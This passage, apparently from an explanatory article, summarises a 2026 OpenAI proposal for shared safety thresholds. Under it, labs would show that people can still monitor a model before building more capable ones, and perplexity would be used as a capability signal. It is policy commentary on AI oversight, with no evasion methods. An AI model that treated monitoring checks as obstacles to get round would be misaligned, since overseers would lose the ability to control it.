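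OpenAI has since proposed that developers adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Shared thresholds would largely remove that problem and much of the reason to lower safeguards when a competitor does. But the proposal does not specify the level of the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity could help show that a model has become more capable, but a developer would need separate evidence that people can still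 monitor it.
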